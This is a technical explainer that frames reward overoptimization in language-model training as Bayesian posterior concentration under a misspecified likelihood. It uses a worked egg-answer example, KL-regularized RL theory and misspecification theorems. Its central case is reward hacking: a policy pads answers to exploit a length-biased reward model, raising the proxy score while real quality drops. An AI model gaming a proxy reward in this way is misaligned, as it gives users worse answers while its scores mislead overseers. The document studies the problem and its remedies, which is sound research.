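# Reward overoptimization as posterior concentration under a misspecified likelihood

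## What are reward overoptimization and a misspecified likelihood?

Reward overoptimization is a failure in the training of language models. Because nobody has a formula for a good answer, developers train a second model to score answers, then train the language model to get high scores. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the scores keep rising, because the scoring model only approximates what people want. A similar failure occurs in statistics, where an inference based on a wrong assumption about how the data arose can become more certain of a wrong conclusion as more data come in. The first failure may be an instance of the second. If so, statistical theory provides a prediction about overoptimization and some remedies for it.

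### A padded answer

Suppose people ask a chatbot how to boil an egg, and it gives one of three answers. The first gives complete instructions in 100 words, the second uses 50 words but leaves out the timing, and the third uses 800 words, with so much irrelevant history that the instructions are hard to find. The scoring model measures quality correctly, except that it adds a small bonus of 0.2 points for every 100 words.

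| Answer | Words | Chance before optimization | Quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Full | 100 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Padded | 800 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Optimizing the chatbot lightly for high scores mostly replaces terse answers with full ones, while optimizing it harder leads it to pad the full answers. The bonus per word is small, but seven hundred extra words add 1.4 points to the score, which outweighs the 1.2-point drop in quality from the padding.

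Although the numbers are fictional, real scoring models do have this bias. Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, describe length bias as the usual tendency of such models to rate longer responses higher whatever their quality. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning under a length-biased score doubled the average answer length of the open model Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

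Training optimizes a **proxy reward**, r, in place of the **gold reward**, g, which is the quality one really wants. The terms come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large, fixed scoring model as the "gold standard" because asking people about every answer was too expensive. In experiments, "gold" therefore often means a stronger measure of quality than the proxy, not the true quality. Overoptimization occurs when more optimization raises r but lowers g.

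*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. Overoptimization improves a model's proxy reward even on fresh prompts, but the proxy reward was never quite the right thing to measure. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a scoring model can be wrong because it overfitted a small set of human judgments.

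### Training a reward model from comparisons

The scoring model is called a **reward model**. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its output layer with a small one that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to score answers consistently, so each training example contains a prompt, the answer a judge chose and the answer the judge rejected.

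Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how judges choose. The standard one is the **Bradley–Terry model**, in which every answer has a hidden score and the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j depends only on the difference:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point of a reward is arbitrary.

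Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. The loss to be minimized for each pair is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below.

A length bonus can enter at this stage even when the code has no mistakes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously take a longer answer for a more thorough one. In the preference data that *RRM* (2024) examines, the chosen answer is the longer of the two in around 60% of pairs. Some of those longer answers surely deserved to be chosen, because fuller answers tend to be longer. But a reward model that could detect only which of two answers is longer would fit those data best by giving the longer one a lead of ln(0.6/0.4),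 about 0.41 points, and it would give the same lead to answers whose extra length is filler.

In the egg example, the proxy reward scores the padded answer 0.2 points higher than the full one. Under Bradley–Terry, that gap implies that 55% of judges would choose the padded answer, whereas the gold rewards imply 23%. Because such answers are rare, the error has little effect on the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, and a developer who checks only that accuracy may never notice it. The error becomes harmful when optimization makes these answers common.

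### Best-of-n, and how to measure the distance travelled

A **policy** is the set of probabilities that a language model gives to the possible answers to a prompt. The policy before optimization is the base policy, π0. The simplest way to improve on it is to draw n answers from it, score them all, and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This method is called **best-of-n**, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Lambert notes that chat services often use related techniques in their more expensive tiers, where extra computation produces a better answer.

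To compare different amounts of optimization one needs a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from π0. The usual choice is the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL divergence:

K = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π0(y) ),

with the sum running over all answers y. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the log of how much more probable each answer has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. K is zero when the policies are identical and grows quickly when the new policy puts real weight on answers that the old one almost never gave.

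Take best-of-4 on the egg question. A terse answer survives only if all four draws are terse, which has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. A padded answer wins whenever at least one of the four is padded, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185. Full answers take the remaining 0.752. So

K = 0.0625 · ln(0.0625/0.50) + 0.752 · ln(0.752/0.45) + 0.185 · ln(0.185/0.05) ≈ −0.13 + 0.39 + 0.24 = 0.50 nats.

Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.74 instead. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so the common name "KL distance" is imprecise.

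The same arithmetic for larger n shows the whole course of overoptimization:

| n | Terse | Full | Padded | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.17 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 0.33 | 1.34 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.39 | −0.15 | 2.75 |

The proxy reward rises in each successive row of the table, but the gold reward peaks at n = 4 and by n = 64 is lower than it was with no optimization.

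Nobody can list every answer that a real language model might give, so researchers use a formula for best-of-n:

K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between the best of n draws and a single draw is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, we can rank all possible answers by proxy reward and give each a position u between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best. If no single answer has noticeable probability, the position of a random draw is uniform on that interval, and the position of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the log of that density over best-of-n draws, which is ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u], with E[ln u] = −1/n. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Each additional nat requires nearly three times as many draws.

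The formula is only an upper bound on K, although papers treated it as exact for years. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n gets, the true K cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula overstates K less severely in the egg example, giving 1.84 nats at n = 16 when the true value is 1.34. Beirami and colleagues also proved that if no answer has probability above δ, the formula overstates K by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore usually close for long free-form answers, because each one is very improbable, but it can be badly off for one-word answers.

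### KL-regularized reinforcement learning

The other method changes the model itself. In **reinforcement learning** the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, over and over. Left alone, this can carry the policy a very long way from where it began. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for the distance, and the goal becomes to maximize

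(mean proxy reward) − β · K.

The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Its inverse, λ = 1/β, is the **optimization pressure**. Near λ = 0 the policy stays close to the base policy, and as λ grows the proxy reward counts for more relative to the penalty. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularization, present in most implementations as of 2026. The maximization problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π0(y) · exp(λ · r(y)). This product has the same form as the prior times the likelihood in Bayes' theorem.

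### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising beliefs using data. *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014) illustrates it with a drawer of five coins. Two are fair, two are bent so that they land heads 60% of the time, and one lands heads 90% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. The problem is to infer which kind of coin they picked.

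The **prior** is the probability of each kind of coin before the toss, here 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The **likelihood** is the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis, here 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying the two gives 0.20, 0.24 and 0.18, and dividing by the sum of these products, 0.62, gives the **posterior** probabilities, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.29. The posterior is therefore proportional to the likelihood times the prior. After a second head, we multiply by the likelihood again and the posterior becomes 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, so the rarest kind of coin is now the most probable.

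Each toss contributes another likelihood factor, while the prior enters only once. With enough tosses, the prior hardly matters and the posterior increasingly concentrates on one hypothesis. Under mild conditions, if one of the hypotheses correctly describes how the data arise, the posterior concentrates on that one. This property, called consistency, is a large part of why people trust Bayesian inference when they have plenty of data.

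### When the likelihood is wrong

Now suppose the coin is fair, but the person recording the tosses writes down a third of the tails as heads. Two thirds of the recorded tosses will be heads. The analyst does not know about the errors and keeps using 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9.

None of those values is right for the data the analyst sees. The likelihood is **misspecified**, which means the assumed set of rules for how data arise does not contain the true one. After 30 recorded tosses, 20 of them heads, the posterior gives about 80% probability to the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. After 300 tosses in the same proportion, the odds for that coin over the fair one are more than a million to one, even though the coin being tossed is fair.

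More tosses cannot help, because they are all recorded with the same fault. They remove the uncertainty that comes from having little data, but they don't correct the error in the assumption. A better likelihood would help. An analyst who knew about the fault would use two thirds as the fair coin's chance of a recorded head, and the same 300 tosses would then favor the fair coin.

*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under regularity conditions, a misspecified posterior concentrates around the **pseudo-true value**. This is the member of the assumed family with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the data to its own. When two thirds of the recorded tosses are heads, that divergence is 0.009 nats for the 60% coin, 0.057 for the fair coin and 0.201 for the 90% coin, so the posterior concentrates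 on the 60% coin. That is the wrong answer about the coin, even though it describes the record better than the other two. The paper warns that a pseudo-true value may be neither meaningful nor desirable.

Maximum likelihood estimates also converge to the pseudo-true value, which *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification". This applies to reward models because developers fit them by maximum likelihood. If judges respond to length as well as quality, and a Bradley–Terry model has to explain their choices with one score per answer, then more comparisons from the same judges will estimate the length bonus more precisely without removing it.

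### The thesis

The target policy of KL-regularized training has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the base policy as the prior and the proxy reward multiplied by λ as the log-likelihood. If the proxy reward is wrong, the likelihood is misspecified, and gold reward falls when increasing λ concentrates the posterior on outputs with high proxy reward but low gold reward.

The first of these sentences is established mathematics. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026), for example, derives it and calls the result a Gibbs posterior. The second is an inference that combines this result with the theory of misspecified models. It involves two likelihoods that are easy to confuse. The Bradley–Terry likelihood connects judges' choices to scores while the reward model is being trained. The exponential of the proxy reward then serves as a likelihood while the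 policy is being trained, and it carries over any errors the reward model learned. Raising λ at this stage has the same effect as more tosses in the coin example, except that it adds no new evidence and only gives the same proxy reward more weight.

A new name for the fall in gold reward would add little by itself, so the account should be tested in two ways. The first is whether it predicts the rise, peak and decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues and others have measured. The second is whether statisticians' remedies for misspecification, such as raising the likelihood to a power below one or requiring the data to match the model only roughly, keep the gold reward from falling.

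## In what sense is an optimized policy a Bayesian posterior?

The claim that KL-regularized training aims at a posterior rests on a few lines of algebra. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π0(y) ).

Since β = 1/λ, both terms fit under one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [π0(y) · exp(λ · r(y))] ).

The product in square brackets is positive, but it doesn't add up to one over all answers, so it is not yet a policy. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(λ · r(y)), gives the tilted policy, π_λ. Replacing the product with Z · π_λ(y) then gives

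J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ),

where the last term is the KL divergence of π from the tilted policy. Nothing in β · ln Z depends on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the tilted policy is the one and only maximizer. The proof needs r to have an upper limit, which keeps Z finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the derivation in this form. Fan reaches the same policy with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to one.

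For the egg question at λ = 1, the three products are 0.50 · e^0.1 = 0.55 for the terse answer, 0.45 · e^1.2 = 1.49 for the full one and 0.05 · e^1.4 = 0.20 for the padded one. Their sum is Z = 2.25, so the tilted policy gives terse answers 25% of the time, full ones 66% and padded ones 9%. The arithmetic is the same as in the coin example, except that exp(λ · r) replaces the probability of heads.

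### Training as variational inference

Nobody can do this division for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible 100-token answers. Developers instead adjust the weights of a network, which can represent only some policies. But the formula for J holds for every π, so the policy with the highest J among those is also the closest to the tilted policy in KL divergence.

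Statisticians do the same thing, called **variational inference**, when a posterior would take too long to compute. They pick a manageable family of distributions and search it for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used this equivalence to explain the purpose of the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. They called this distribution collapse and noted that it would happen even with a perfect reward, so it is a different problem from having the wrong reward. In their view, the penalty turns reward maximization into updating a prior, so it is not an ad hoc fix. They also argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, because it degenerates without the penalty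 and because methods outside reinforcement learning that match a target distribution work about as well as the usual KL-penalized training.

One objection is that a person who wants a translation wants the best one, not a sample from a distribution. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that there is a case for this, but reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is and that the single most probable output is often poor. These are reasons to keep some spread, but they don't show that the tilted policy has the right amount.

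Their paper distinguished modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, from inference, which means approximating it. Either can fail without the other, and they called choosing a target that doesn't capture people's preferences "misspecifying the model". They did not develop this into an account of overoptimization. Their main argument took the reward model as given, and they noted only in the limitations section that a reward model is always a proxy. In the same section, they acknowledged that the Bayesian view did not yet explain why mean reward in earlier experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of K. Any theory of overoptimization also has to account for that regularity.

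### What corresponds to what

| Bayesian inference | KL-regularized training |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | An answer y to a fixed prompt |
| Prior | Base policy, π0(y) |
| Log-likelihood | λ · r(y), up to a constant |
| Amount of evidence | Optimization pressure, λ |
| Overall probability of the data | Z, up to a constant factor |
| Posterior | Tilted policy |
| Variational approximation | Trained policy |

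The hypotheses here are answers instead of the kinds of coin in the coin example, so when the posterior becomes nearly certain, the chatbot gives nearly the same answer every time.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the KL penalty as setting the strength of the update (see the row for λ). Training with no penalty is then an infinitely strong update, as if the evidence were beyond doubt.

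*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats successive rounds of training as successive pieces of evidence, with each round's posterior serving as the next round's prior. The exponents add. If a developer trains to the optimum at λ = 5, makes the result the new base policy, and trains to the optimum again at λ = 5 with the same proxy reward, the outcome is the tilted policy for λ = 10. A penalty measured from a base policy that is reset each round therefore doesn't limit how far the model moves in total.

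### A case in which the match is exact

A likelihood is the probability of an observation, which the table does not specify. We can supply one by imagining a judge who declares an answer either acceptable or unacceptable. We first subtract a constant from the rewards so that the highest is zero, which leaves the tilted policy unchanged because the constant cancels when we divide by Z. We then assume that the judge accepts answer y with probability exp(r(y)), which is a valid probability because r(y) is at most zero. If the base policy produces an answer and the judge accepts it, Bayes' theorem gives each possible answer y a posterior probability proportional to π0(y) · exp(r(y)).

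Korbak and colleagues give this construction in an appendix, for one signal. Extending it takes one more step. If n judges decide independently, the probability that they all accept is exp(r(y)) multiplied by itself n times, and the posterior is proportional to

π0(y) · exp(n · r(y)).

This is exactly the tilted policy at λ = n. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies probabilities in the same way to combine judgments about different properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It assumes the judgments are independent given the prompt and the answer.

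For the egg question, the construction gives these numbers:

| | Terse | Full | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance that a judge accepts | 0.27 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Chance if judges went by quality alone | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Policy before any signal | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Policy after 1 acceptance | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Policy after 5 acceptances | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Policy after 20 acceptances | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

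The second row applies the same rule to the gold reward. The likelihood in the first row is misspecified because under it judges always accept the padded answer, whereas judges who went by quality would accept it 30% of the time. An error that was the same for every answer would cancel, as the constant did, so only errors that differ between answers, such as a length bonus, can mislead the policy.

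The construction also shows why raising λ adds no new evidence. Twenty independent judges would provide a lot of evidence, but real training has one reward model, which gives the same output every time it evaluates a given response. The correct posterior would therefore stay at n = 1, while training at λ = 20 counts that one output twenty times.

### What a true posterior requires

Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks when a KL-regularized update is literally a Bayesian posterior rather than merely having the same form. This requires a single joint distribution over answers and signals from which both the base policy and the updated policy follow. The reward can then no longer be chosen freely, because for every answer λ · r(y) − ln Z must equal the **pointwise mutual information** between the answer and the signal, which is the logarithm of the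 factor by which the signal changes that answer's probability. These factors must average to exactly 1 under the base policy. After one acceptance in the egg example, the pointwise mutual information is −0.71 for the terse answer, 0.39 for the full one and 0.59 for the padded one. Ortega stresses that being a true posterior is an additional assumption that KL regularization doesn't guarantee.

The imaginary judge supplies a joint distribution for any reward with an upper limit, which makes this condition look easy to meet, but that distribution also determines how the policy should change when the judge says "unacceptable". In the egg example, the policy should then move to 82% terse answers, 18% full ones and no padded ones. The judge accepts 55% of answers drawn from the base policy and rejects 45%, and averaging the two updated policies with those weights gives back the base policy. Because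 no padded answers remain after a rejection, the model implies that nobody ever rejects one, which a developer could check by asking people.

The tilted policy is therefore always an exact posterior under some model that we can construct afterwards. It is a posterior given real human judgments only if people accept answers with the probabilities that model assumes.

### Is a reward a log-probability?

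If r is an ordinary reward model's score, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a judge prefers one answer to the other. This almost certainly doesn't equal the difference between their log-probabilities of being acceptable.

Wang and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose judges prefer one answer to some reference answer 99% of the time, and prefer another to the same reference 99.9% of the time. The two rewards differ by about 2.3, so tilting at λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by ten. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably. The paper's alternative is to call an answer "good" if a judge would prefer it to the reference, and to use the log-probability of that event,

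ln σ( r(y) − r_ref ),

as the reward, where r_ref is the reference answer's reward. The odds then change by a factor of only 1.01. With this reward, and if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the tilted policy at λ = 1 is exactly the base policy conditioned on the answer being good. *BRAIn* (2024) aims at the same kind of posterior, and notes that the link between reward and the probability of being good depends on the assumptions behind the reward model.

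The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the algebra. Fan allows for it by calling exp(λ · r) a pseudo-likelihood. It does mean that λ has no natural unit. Doubling every score and halving λ leaves the policy unchanged, so λ = 1 means "one observation" only when r is a log-probability. This will matter for power posteriors, which give evidence less than its full weight and so require us to know what full weight is.

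Better calibration would not remove a bias either, because the transformed reward increases with r and so ranks the answers in the same order. With the full answer as the reference, the padded answer has a 55% chance of being "good" and the full answer has a 50% chance. The padded answer gains probability more slowly than it does under the raw reward, but with enough optimization pressure it still ends up with most of the probability.

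Fan predicts that rewards which are too sharp or badly calibrated will cause overoptimization. This is close to the misspecification account, but Fan's explanation is that the posterior has too little overlap with the base policy. In the egg example, the posterior goes wrong because the proxy reward ranks the padded answer above the full one. The posterior would still go wrong if padded answers were common under the base policy.

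### Which reward is it a posterior for?

The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can differ from prompt to prompt. Ortega finds the same ambiguity when inferring rewards from a posterior, which determines them only up to a constant for each context.

This doesn't affect the policy, because the constant cancels. It does matter for anything nonlinear, such as ln σ, so one has to subtract the reference answer's reward first. The acceptance probabilities in the egg table therefore depend on a convention. Lowering every reward by another point would make the imaginary judges stricter with every answer but leave the policy the same.

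The ambiguity also points to a problem with calling a policy a posterior at all. Solving the formula for the tilted policy for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) + β · ln Z.

Any policy that can produce the same answers as the base policy is the exact posterior for some reward. This includes a chatbot degraded by training, which is the exact posterior for a reward that favors its degraded answers. Calling a policy a posterior is therefore informative only if the reward is specified in advance. In the account tested here, that reward is the proxy.

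### Trained policies only approximate the target

The equivalence holds at the optimum, which training may not reach. Korbak says that training on human feedback implements conditioning only "in the limit", and separates this from a stronger claim about models trained in practice. Hubinger and colleagues call the stronger claim the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the trained model still predicts text as the base model did, but conditioned on something. They consider it plausible but uncertain, because training might instead produce an agent that pursues high reward and could behave quite differently in new situations.

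A policy with a high J can still be far from the target. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, and a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. At high λ, the target is close to the base policy with the invalid outputs removed. One candidate produces valid outputs 93% of the time and differs from this filtered policy by 7% of its probability. Another produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts most of its probability on a single output, and differs by 54%. At high enough λ, J favors the second. A network that cannot represent the target exactly may therefore lose variety even when the reward is correct.

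*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) approximates the target without changing the model's weights, by sampling from the posterior. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel and periodically drops the unpromising ones and duplicates the promising ones, based on a second model's estimates of future reward. With perfect estimates and enough copies, the results would follow the tilted policy. Given enough computation, the method outperformed a standard training algorithm in the paper's tests.

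In the egg example, best-of-4 gives 6% terse, 75% full and 19% padded answers. The tilted policy with the same K, at λ of about 2.55, gives 5% terse, 80% full and 15% padded.

Comparing several approximations can separate the two failures that Korbak and colleagues distinguished. If gold reward falls in much the same way under methods that approximate the target differently, the target is probably at fault. Measured curves are needed to determine how far the usual training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fall short of the tilted policy.

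### The posterior over rewards

So far "posterior" has meant a distribution over answers. Papers on reward models often use the word for a distribution over reward functions, given judges' comparisons. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) computes one with the Bradley–Terry model as its likelihood, and uses the posterior's width to measure how many different rewards fit the data. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that ordinary reward models ignore the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of comparisons. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used this uncertainty to reduce overoptimization in best-of-n sampling.

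The posterior over rewards comes from real data and narrows as judges make more comparisons, whereas the posterior over answers comes from acceptances that nobody has observed and narrows as a developer raises λ. Ten thousand comparisons might give a very precise estimate of the length bonus, 0.2 points per 100 words, while a low λ leaves the chatbot giving all three answers about eggs. With ten comparisons the bonus might be almost anything, but training on the best guess at λ = 20 would still make the chatbot give one answer almost every time.

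The rise and fall of gold reward as λ grows concerns the posterior over answers, while whether more comparisons would have corrected the proxy concerns the posterior over rewards. Remedies can apply to either. Raising the likelihood in the posterior over answers to a power below one has the same effect on the policy as lowering λ. Doing the same to the likelihood of judges' comparisons keeps a wider range of reward functions plausible. Making the proxy reward coarser changes the posterior over answers directly, while averaging over several reward models uses the uncertainty in the posterior over rewards.

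## Where does a posterior concentrate when its model is wrong?

When the person recording the coin tosses wrote down a third of the tails as heads, the posterior concentrated on the 60% coin, the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the recorded tosses. A short calculation shows why KL divergence determines where the posterior concentrates.

### The posterior after many observations

Suppose n independent observations x_1, …, x_n come from a true distribution p0, and each hypothesis θ gives an observation x the probability p_θ(x). The posterior is then proportional to

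prior(θ) · p_θ(x_1) · p_θ(x_2) · … · p_θ(x_n).

We can divide this by the probability of the same data under p0, which is the same for every hypothesis and so leaves the posterior unchanged. The result is

prior(θ) · exp( −n · A_n(θ) ), where A_n(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ln( p0(x_i) / p_θ(x_i) ).

A_n(θ) is an average over the observations, and by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value. That expected value is the KL divergence of the true distribution from the hypothesis. For large n, the posterior therefore behaves like

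prior(θ) · exp( −n · KL(p0 ‖ p_θ) ).

Random fluctuations in the exponent still grow like √n, but the contribution from a difference in KL divergence between two hypotheses grows like n, so it eventually outweighs them.

In the coin example, the divergences of the 60% coin and the fair coin differ by 0.0472 nats, so each recorded toss multiplies the odds for the 60% coin over the fair coin by about 1.05 (e^0.0472) on average.

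The prior can only delay this, unless it gives the closest hypothesis zero probability. If the prior had favored the fair coin over the 60% coin by a million to one, the two would have become equally probable after about 293 tosses, because ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.82 and 13.82/0.0472 ≈ 293.

The direction of the divergence also matters, because it averages over what actually happens. A hypothesis that gives zero probability to something that happens has infinite divergence, and one such observation eliminates it. Giving probability to things that never happen raises the divergence much less.

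Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, proves concentration for any sequence of distributions of the form prior(θ) · exp(−n · f_n(θ)). One version of the theorem has these conditions:

- f_n(θ) approaches a limit f(θ) for every θ, and f is continuous at a point θ_0.
- The prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of θ_0.
- Outside any such neighborhood, f_n eventually stays above f(θ_0) by some margin.

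The model does not have to be correct, and no data are required, since the functions f_n can come from any source. When there are data, f_n is the average negative log-likelihood, and the law of large numbers gives the limit for each θ separately. The margin is harder to establish because it has to hold for all distant hypotheses at once, and a model with infinitely many hypotheses may always contain some that fit the data well by chance.

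### The theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart

Berk (1966) found that when the model is wrong, the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models too large to describe with finitely many parameters, such as all mixtures of normal distributions with means in some interval, and found how fast the posterior concentrates.

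Let P* be the distribution in the model closest to the truth, and let d be a distance between distributions in the model. The theorem concerns a radius ε_n that shrinks to zero as n grows, but slowly enough that n · ε_n² goes to infinity. The theorem has two conditions, apart from requirements that certain averages be finite.

The **prior mass** condition requires the prior to give a probability of at least exp(−L · n · ε_n²), for some constant L, to the distributions that are nearly as good as P*. These are the distributions whose expected log-likelihood per observation is at most ε_n² below that of P*, and whose log-likelihood ratio to P* has an expected square of at most ε_n².

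**Testing.** For every ε larger than ε_n, at most exp(n · ε_n²) convex sets must be enough to cover all the distributions at a distance between ε and 2ε from P*, and each set must be distinguishable from P* using the data. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. A set is distinguishable from P* if, for each member p, some power α between 0 and 1 makes the expected value of (p/p*)^α at most exp(−ε²/4).

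If both conditions hold, the posterior probability of everything farther than M · ε_n from P* goes to zero, for any large enough constant M.

The proof compares exponential terms. The prior-mass condition ensures that the total contribution of the good distributions is not too small. The testing condition ensures that n observations multiply the weight of each distant set by about exp(−n · ε²/4), and that there are too few such sets to offset this reduction. Kleijn and van der Vaart call the testing condition an entropy condition because the logarithm of the number of sets measures the complexity of the model. The posterior concentrates more slowly when the model is more complex.

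For ordinary models with finitely many parameters, a refined version of the theorem gives a radius proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the data halves it. For the mixtures of normal distributions, the radius is proportional to (log n)/√n. Kleijn and van der Vaart suggest, as a rough interpretation, that the posterior approaches the closest distribution at the best rate the model allows. A posterior can therefore narrow at the usual rate even when its model is wrong, so that rate is not evidence that the model is right.

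### Two equally wrong coins

A model may contain more than one closest distribution. If it contains only normal distributions with variance 1 and means of at least 1 or at most −1, and the true mean is 0, those with means −1 and 1 are equally close. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the posterior then concentrates near the set of closest points. Their theorem does not determine how the posterior divides its probability among them.

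Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, work through a simpler case. The model allows only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, with equal prior probabilities. A head is four times as probable under the second coin, and a tail is four times as probable under the first. If we measure evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds, the evidence for the 80% coin is

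2 · (number of heads − number of tails).

Now suppose the real coin is fair. Both hypotheses then have a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from it, so the evidence favors neither on average and follows a random walk with steps of 2 bits. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which makes the evidence about 20 bits, or odds of about a million to one.

After 100 tosses, the posterior has a 76% chance of favoring one of the coins by at least 256 to 1, and a 37% chance of favoring one by at least a million to one. It is 50:50 only 8% of the time, when heads and tails come out exactly even. Someone who saw only the final posterior would usually conclude that the data had shown which coin was right, although the two hypotheses are equally bad. More tosses make this worse, because the typical size of the evidence grows like √n.

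Grünwald and van Ommen note that Yang (2007) called a version of this the fair balance paradox and conjectured that it explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees tend to be overconfident.

The posterior's history does contain a sign that neither coin is correct. The evidence follows a random walk, which keeps returning to zero, on average about 7 times in the first 100 tosses and 79 times in the first 10,000. At every return the posterior is back at 50:50, and it may then become nearly certain of the other coin. If one of the coins were correct, the evidence would soon drift away from zero and almost never come back.

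If the real coin's probability of heads is not 0.5, one hypothesis is closer to the truth, and the posterior eventually concentrates on it, though this can be slow. If the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% coin is closer, but there is about a 10% chance that 50 tosses fail to favor it. If the real coin landed heads 80% of the time, that chance would be less than one in ten thousand.

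### Why convexity matters

If the model contained every coin from 20% to 80%, it would include the fair coin and the problem would disappear. But for larger models, filling the gaps between parameter values may not be enough.

Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, examine which assumptions concentration needs. The usual assumption is that, for any margin, the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions whose KL divergence from the truth is within that margin of the smallest possible. In one of their examples, this holds but the prior gives no probability to distributions that resemble the one closest to the truth. In a second example, the prior gives probability to such distributions, but the posterior still fails to concentrate.

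When the model is wrong, a distribution can have almost the same divergence from the truth as the closest distribution in the model without resembling that closest distribution at all. This can't happen when the model is correct, because the closest distribution is then the truth itself, and any distribution with a small divergence from the truth must resemble it. The two coins are an extreme case, since they have equal divergences but make opposite predictions.

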